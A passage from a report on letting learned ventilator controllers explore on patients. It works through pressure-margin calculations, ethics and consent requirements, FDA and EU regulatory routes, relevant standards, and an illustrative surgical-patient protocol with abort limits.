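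The best argument for letting algorithms explore on patients is that clinicians already explore by trial and error. This is persuasive for brain stimulation, where the alternative is months of manual adjustment. It also applies to slow ventilator settings, which clinicians readjust according to the patient's response. It is much weaker for valve commands, because ordinary care does not include random pulses of gas, so each one would be an additional exposure.

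### How far the test-lung protocol carries over to a patient

Gao and colleagues had already successfully used the ventilator study's general plan in people, adding limited random changes to a trusted baseline and training the controller offline. The sizes of the changes do not carry over, because Suo and colleagues mostly increased the flow of gas, whereas Gao and colleagues treated the clinician's setting as a maximum.

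An example shows why a ventilator team should do the same. Take a sedated patient with C = 30, R = 10, a PEEP of 10 and a PIP of 25 cmH2O. Each breath delivers about 15 × 30 = 450 mL. Suppose the pressure limit is 30, the sensor may be wrong by 3, the baseline overshoots by 1, and the pressure rises by another 0.3 before an abort takes effect. That leaves

30 − 25 − 3 − 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 cmH2O

for a perturbation near the end of the breath. A change that small would be hard to tell from the normal variation between breaths.

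The team could instead lower the target to 20 cmH2O for one breath in ten and add a pulse to that breath. A triangular pulse that lasts 0.4 seconds and peaks at 0.3 litres per second adds at most 4 cmH2O without feedback, 3 from resistance and 1 from the added volume. The reading stays at about 24, or 25 with overshoot, which is no higher than in an ordinary breath. A constant sensor error also matters less, because if the sensor reads 3 cmH2O too low, exploratory and ordinary breaths both actually reach 28.

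The pressure ceiling isn't enough by itself. In Tingay and colleagues' study of lambs, faster inflation caused more injury, so the team should also keep the peak flow and total volume below those of an ordinary breath. The team should cancel the pulse as soon as it detects a breathing effort, because during an effort the airway pressure no longer shows how far the lung is stretched.

Exploring lower targets also carries a risk. An exploratory breath with a target of 20 could deliver up to a third less gas, so doing this in one breath in ten could reduce the gas delivered per minute by about 3%. Arterial carbon dioxide is roughly inversely proportional to ventilation, so it would rise from 45 to about 46.5 mmHg if this continued. That is a small change for most adults, but *Autonomous control of ventilation through closed-loop adaptive respiratory pacing* notes that even a rise or fall of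 1 mmHg can significantly change how a person breathes. In a lightly sedated patient, the experiment could therefore cause the breathing efforts that make its data harder to interpret. Raising the breathing rate from 20 to about 20.7 a minute would roughly compensate.

The staged increase in amplitude would take too long on a single patient. If only one breath in ten is exploratory, the 300 exploratory breaths at each stage take two and a half hours instead of 15 minutes, and five stages take more than twelve hours. By then the patient's compliance may have changed, in which case the early stages would no longer be evidence that the later ones are safe. Most of the evidence for each stage would have to come from test lungs, animals and earlier patients. Sessions on each patient could then be short, with enough breaths to check that the patient's lungs respond as expected.

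Animal experiments would be essential because researchers can examine the lungs afterwards. They could ventilate one group with the baseline alone and another with the same baseline plus perturbations, then compare the tissue. This would test whether the perturbations cause harm, which neither a test lung nor a pressure limit can do. The study could detect common injuries but not rare ones. Even if 63 animals, as many as in the lamb dataset, had no serious complications, the true rate could still be nearly 5%. Researchers would also need animals with damaged lungs, because healthy lungs probably tolerate more.

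For patients, exploring slow settings is easier to justify than exploring valve commands. If a clinician considers two PEEP values equally acceptable, the software could choose between them at random every few hours. The patient might have received either value anyway, and staff would have time to notice a bad response and change the setting back. The resulting data would help train a controller for the slow task, but would not show how the lung responds to an unusual valve command.

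## Getting approval and supervising exploration on patients

Before a team randomly varies how a device treats a patient, it needs approval from an ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board) and usually from a regulator. The board must decide whether the patient may be exposed to added risk to collect data that will mainly help others.

US regulations (21 CFR 56.111) require the board to check that the study minimises risk, and that the remaining risk is reasonable given any benefit to the patient and the importance of the knowledge expected from the study. A sedated patient depends on the ventilator but gains nothing from a random pulse of gas, so the benefit of ventilation can't justify the pulse. The board has to weigh the risk of the pulse against the value of the data alone.

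This makes the quality of the experiment an ethical matter. Even gentle pulses expose the patient to risk without benefit if they are too small to reveal how the lung responds. An application should state how precisely the planned breaths will measure that response and why a test lung can't provide the same information.

### Exploring only among settings that clinicians accept

The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that a doctor may choose between two treatments at random if the expert community has no settled view on which is better, a condition he called clinical equipoise. Exploration can follow the same rule. If a clinician would accept a PEEP of either 8 or 10 cmH2O for a patient, software could pick one at random without making the patient's expected outcome worse, as far as anyone knows.

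The objection is that such narrow choices yield too little information. Smaller changes make estimates less precise, so a team that may vary PEEP by 1 cmH2O in either direction needs nine times as much data to reach the same precision as one that may vary it by 3. The first team also learns nothing about values outside the accepted range.

The team can restrict the finished controller to the same range, so that it never needs the missing data. This works well for slow settings, because a clinician can take over when a patient needs something unusual, but a valve controller has to handle unusual moments itself. Ordinary care also doesn't include random pulses, so there is no accepted range of them to choose from. The nearest equivalent is to keep every exploratory breath milder than an ordinary one, which reduces the risk but doesn't establish equipoise.

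Experts can also be wrong about which settings are equally good. The SUPPORT trial (2010) randomly assigned 1,316 extremely preterm infants to oxygen-saturation targets of 85–89% or 91–95%, both within the range that doctors then used. In the lower group, 19.9% died before discharge, compared with 16.2% in the higher group, but severe eye disease was about half as common among survivors. In 2013 the US Office for Human Research Protections criticised the consent forms for not explaining such risks, though many ethicists defended the trial. A consent form for exploration should therefore say that the setting will be chosen at random and that the choice could affect the patient's health.

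### When the patient is sedated

A sedated patient can't consent, so a relative or other legal representative usually decides. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, limits what a representative may agree to. Research that is unlikely to benefit the patient must be intended to help the group the patient belongs to, be impossible to do with people who can consent, and carry only minimal risk and burden.

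Data on basic lung mechanics can come from adults awaiting planned surgery. They can decide days beforehand whether to consent, and many will be on a ventilator under anaesthesia anyway. Most have fairly healthy lungs, so they can't represent patients with ARDS, but they are the right people to start with. The team must not prolong the anaesthetic to collect more data or, in intensive care, deepen sedation to suppress breathing efforts that would spoil the recordings.

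US rules allow some studies without consent, but these exceptions are a poor fit for exploration. The exception for emergency research (21 CFR 50.24) requires a prospect of direct benefit to the patient. Since January 2024, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also let review boards waive consent for some minimal-risk studies. A board might waive consent for a study that chooses between two routine PEEP values, although the SUPPORT trial is a reason for caution. It should not do so for a study that sends random commands to the valves.

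### Permission to run a study in the United States

An investigational device exemption (IDE) allows a team to test an unapproved device on people, or an approved device with altered control software. The rules in 21 CFR Part 812 separate studies by risk. A device poses a "significant risk" if it could seriously harm the subject. The rules list several groups of such devices, including implants and devices that support life, and a catch-all category covers the rest.

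A controller that explores valve settings on patients is almost certainly a significant-risk device, because a ventilator supports life and a bad command could injure a lung. The team therefore needs approval from both the ethics board and the FDA. The FDA's approval is complete if the agency doesn't object or ask for changes within 30 days of receiving the application. A device without significant risk needs only the ethics board's approval and is subject to lighter rules on records and monitoring.

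Exploring slow settings, such as PEEP, may be simpler. If staff take PEEP values from a random list and enter them by hand on a cleared ventilator, for its labeled uses, most of Part 812 doesn't apply, although the study still needs ethical review and consent. If software chooses the values and sends them to the ventilator, that software may be an investigational device.

The team also needs a plan for retraining the controller during the study. Part 812 lets a sponsor make minor developmental changes and notify the FDA within five working days, but a significant design change needs approval first. A retrained neural network could behave very differently even if its code is the same. The team should freeze the software for each group of patients, or describe the update rule and its tests in the original application.

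### What the FDA expects of closed-loop devices

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something about the patient and adjust treatment in response. One of its examples is a ventilator that changes the oxygen fraction or PEEP according to blood oxygen. The guidance isn't binding and mainly concerns applications to sell a device, but the FDA says many of its recommendations can also support an IDE.

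The slow task of choosing settings clearly falls within this scope, but waveform tracking may not. Lenz's commentary on the 2021 draft, *Keeping the Patient in the Loop*, distinguishes controlling a physical measurement, such as pressure, from controlling a physiologic one. Airway pressure in a ventilated patient is partly physical and partly physiologic. Teams can ask the FDA whether a device is in scope through its Q-Submission process before they formally apply. A team with a learned controller should use that process even if the scope is clear, because the guidance leaves machine learning specifics to those discussions.

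Several of the recommendations need a stricter reading when the device explores:

| Recommendation | Application to exploration |
|---|---|
| Limit the amount, the rate of change and the total, including what the body has not yet responded to | Wait for the effect of one PEEP change before making another |
| Set criteria for entering and leaving automatic control | Start only if the patient is stable and the sensors agree |
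| Provide a fallback mode that doesn't obstruct staff | Stop all random changes, then let staff take over with one action |
| Record settings, mode switches and interventions | Also record each random change separately from the baseline's command |
| Test under worst-case disturbances | Apply the largest perturbation during a simulated cough or blockage |

During a handover, the display should show why the mode changed and what treatment the patient recently received. For example, a clinician who takes control one minute after a random PEEP change needs to know about the change, because the patient may still be responding to it.

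The guidance also warns that good control can hide a patient's decline. Suppose a controller keeps carbon dioxide at 45 mmHg by raising PIP from 20 to 28 cmH2O over two hours. The carbon dioxide alarm stays silent while the lungs get stiffer. An exploring device should therefore have alarms for the amount of support it delivers as well as for the result.

Two automatic controllers can also interfere with each other. If one explores PEEP while another adjusts oxygen to hold blood saturation steady, the second hides much of the effect of changing PEEP, along with the early signs of a bad choice. The team should either keep the oxygen setting constant during exploration or include the oxygen fraction among the measured outcomes.

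How often a controller changes a setting also matters. The FDA gives the example of a clinical study that tests a rule with hourly changes to a drug infusion, and an automatic controller that then applies the same rule more often. The study doesn't establish that the more frequent changes are safe. Similarly, clinicians' experience of changing PEEP every few hours would not support random changes every few minutes.

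In its guidance, the FDA recommends testing the controller on a different patient model from the one used to design it, and checking the test model against independent data. Retesting a controller in the learned simulator it was trained in would not meet this recommendation. Naming a watching clinician as the safeguard is also not enough. If safety depends on someone noticing a problem and stepping in, the FDA asks for tests showing that users can do so, and nobody could pass such a test for valve commands.

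### Can an approved device keep learning?

A manufacturer normally needs new FDA authorisation before making a significant change to a device. With a predetermined change control plan, it can get permission for specified changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The current edition, from 2025, keeps these three parts. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that a manufacturer can make a change under a plan without a further application only if the device remains safe and effective.

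The 2024 text explicitly includes software that updates itself in use. The FDA said it would consider plans for such updates and suggested that manufacturers set limits on the updates. Manufacturers must also state in the plan whether every device will change in the same way or whether the software may develop differently for each hospital or even each patient.

Its one ventilator example is a more modest, hypothetical case in which software recommends settings and a clinician enters them. The manufacturer collects data on a group of patients it previously had too little data on, retrains the model and checks it against patient outcomes and adverse events. It then releases the update at the relevant hospitals. If the manufacturer has to test against a different reference standard from the one in its plan, it needs a new application.

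A plan could therefore cover retraining on records from ordinary use, perhaps automatically. A plan alone probably could not authorise random exploration, because the FDA reviews it as part of an application to sell a device, and the changes must maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. A random pulse given to collect data is an experiment on the patient, so it still needs ethical review and consent. A manufacturer might instead ask the FDA to authorise a device that chooses at random between clinically equivalent settings from the start, and use the plan only for retraining.

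This leaves a gap, because the records that a plan could most easily cover come from the controller's own decisions and contain little information about other commands.

There is little precedent. A review of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 found that only 43 had a change control plan (RAPS, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The agency's broader guidance on managing AI devices after approval has been in draft since January 2025. Finishing it is a priority for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

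### The rules in the European Union

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires that a clinical investigation's expected benefits to the subjects or to public health justify its risks. An adult who can consent may therefore join a study that mainly helps others.

Article 64 sets much stricter conditions for people who lost the capacity to decide before they had given or refused consent. Their legal representative must agree, and it must be impossible to get comparable data from people who can consent or by other methods. There must also be scientific grounds to expect a direct benefit to that person that outweighs the risks and burdens. Exploration purely to collect data does not meet this last condition, which strengthens the case for starting with surgical patients, who can consent in advance.

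These provisions apply to studies that support a device's approval. An academic study without that purpose must meet a shorter list of MDR requirements, and national law governs much of the rest.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. It counts AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale, as with ventilators. The July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for medical devices, according to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

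Manufacturers had asked for a single route through the MDR, but the final compromise kept both laws in force side by side. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, welcomes the delay in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, which gives the same 2028 date. The duties could still change before then, because a separate European Commission proposal, described in Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, would take medical devices out of the default scope of the high-risk rules.

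Under the Act's version of a change control plan, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the first assessment. Providers also have to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The Act largely exempts research done before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so a team planning a hospital study should take legal advice rather than assume it is exempt.

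### What the standards add

ISO 14971, the general risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and compare the result with criteria set in advance. The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, but its ranking of ways to reduce risk is useful for exploration. Safer design comes first, such as lowering the target pressure before adding a pulse, followed by protective measures such as abort rules, and then warnings and training. A protocol that relies mainly on an attentive clinician reverses this order.

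IEC 60601-1-10 covers closed-loop controllers that act on the body. The FDA recommends this standard for fallback modes, keeping records, analyzing disturbances, and measures of response such as overshoot and settling time. Exploratory perturbations are disturbances that the device itself creates, so the controller should meet its response limits with exploration switched on.

ISO 80601-2-12 sets safety and performance requirements for intensive-care ventilators, including alarms and protection against excess pressure. A ventilator should meet them before a team adds exploration, which rules out the unlicensed PVP1 ventilator in its present form. Exploration also needs abort rules that act faster than ordinary alarms.

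### A protocol that an ethics board could judge

The protocol should list every action the software may take and forbid all others. It should also limit how much exploration each patient undergoes, in both number of breaths and total minutes. The board cannot check a general statement such as "the algorithm will explore safely."

The clinician responsible for the patient should not belong to the research team. This clinician can end the session at any time without giving a reason. An engineer watches the recordings and can also stop the session, but only the clinician can allow it to resume. A physical switch should return control to the baseline without using the experimental software, and an approved ventilator should be ready in case the machine itself fails.

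An independent monitoring board should review the first patient's data before the second patient takes part. US rules don't require such a board for most device studies, but these studies need one because the people who want more data also choose how much risk to take. The board needs access to every recording, including those from sessions that ended early, and the power to halt the study.

The legal deadlines for reporting harm are too long to protect the next patient. Under Part 812, an investigator has ten working days to report an unanticipated adverse device effect to the sponsor and the ethics board. The sponsor has ten working days from receiving notice to report its evaluation. Under EU guidance, sponsors have two calendar days to report an event that indicates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and seven for other reportable events. If harm occurs during exploration, the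 team should suspend all sessions immediately and notify the monitoring board the same day.

The US definition also leaves out harms that the study plan already names. If the plan lists a collapsed lung as a risk, one of the expected kind and severity may not count as unanticipated. The protocol should therefore require reports of every serious event, abort and failed handover, expected or not.

### Illustration: one patient during an operation

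*This example is an illustration and not clinical advice. Clinicians would have to set the values for each patient.*

The patient is an adult with healthy lungs and a predicted body weight of 70 kg who agreed to 40 minutes of data collection a week before a planned leg operation. By the time collection starts, the anaesthetist has given a muscle relaxant for the surgery, so the patient makes no breathing effort. Compliance is 50 mL/cmH2O and resistance is 10 cmH2O per litre per second. With a PEEP of 5 cmH2O, a PIP of 15 cmH2O and 14 breaths a minute, an ordinary breath delivers up to (15 − 5) × 50 = 500 mL, or about 7 mL/kg.

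The software may change one breath in ten. It lowers that breath's target pressure from 15 to 12 cmH2O, which reduces the volume to at most 350 mL. In half of these breaths, chosen at random, it also adds a 0.4-second triangular pulse of gas, starting 0.2 seconds into the breath.

| Minutes | Exploratory breaths | Breaths with a pulse | Peak added flow (L/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 0 | 0 | None |
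| 10–20 | 14 | 7 | 0.1 |
| 20–40 | 28 | 14 | 0.2 |

The larger pulse contains 40 mL. When its flow peaks, 20 mL has gone in, so without feedback it adds

10 × 0.2 + 20/50 = 2.4 cmH2O

and the airway pressure reaches 12 + 2.4 = 14.4 cmH2O. This is below the ordinary PIP of 15. The volume is at most 390 mL, and the peak flow also stays below that of an ordinary breath. The exploratory breaths deliver up to 30% less gas, so total ventilation falls by at most 3%. If that continued, it would raise carbon dioxide from 40 to about 41 mmHg.

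Any of the following ends exploration for this patient:

| Sign | Limit | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|
| Airway pressure | Above 20 cmH2O | Close the inlet, empty to PEEP, resume baseline breaths |
| Volume of one breath | Above 600 mL | The same |
| Pressure sensors | Differ by more than 3 cmH2O | Switch to the backup ventilator |
| Compliance | Below 40 mL/cmH2O | Baseline only; the anaesthetist looks for the cause |
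| Exhaled carbon dioxide | Up by more than 5 mmHg | Baseline only; the anaesthetist adjusts ventilation |
| Blood oxygen saturation | Below 94% | Baseline only; the anaesthetist treats the cause |
| Mean blood pressure | Below 65 mmHg | The same |
| Breathing effort | Any | Cancel the pulse, baseline only |
| Request from the anaesthetist or surgeon | Any | Baseline only |

The pressure limit of 20 cmH2O leaves room for delay and error. Suppose hardware limits the flow to 1 litre per second, an abort takes 40 milliseconds, and compliance is actually only 30 mL/cmH2O. The pressure then rises by another 1.3 cmH2O after the abort is triggered. If the sensor also reads 3 cmH2O too low, the true pressure reaches 20 + 1.3 + 3 = 24.3 cmH2O, which is still below 30 cmH2O.

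The volume limit needs a flow sensor on the inlet side.

The board should also see how little one patient can teach. If the peak pressure varies by 0.4 cmH2O between breaths, as it did on the child-sized test lung, comparing the 14 larger pulses with the 14 breaths without one gives a standard error of

0.4 × √(1/14 + 1/14) = 0.15 cmH2O

The measured rise would therefore be uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction, compared with a predicted rise of 2.4. That is precise enough to check whether the lung responds roughly as the simulator predicts, but not to train a controller. Collecting 1,000 breaths with a pulse would take 48 such patients.

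An anaesthetist who does not know the session's details examines the patient's breathing after 24 hours, and the monitoring board reviews the result before anyone else takes part. Some patients develop lung complications after surgery even when no exploration takes place, so the board needs complication rates from similar patients for comparison. Even if the first 20 patients have no serious complication, the true rate could be as high as 14%. The main reason to approve this protocol is therefore its design, which keeps the pressure, flow and volume of each exploratory breath below those of an ordinary breath.
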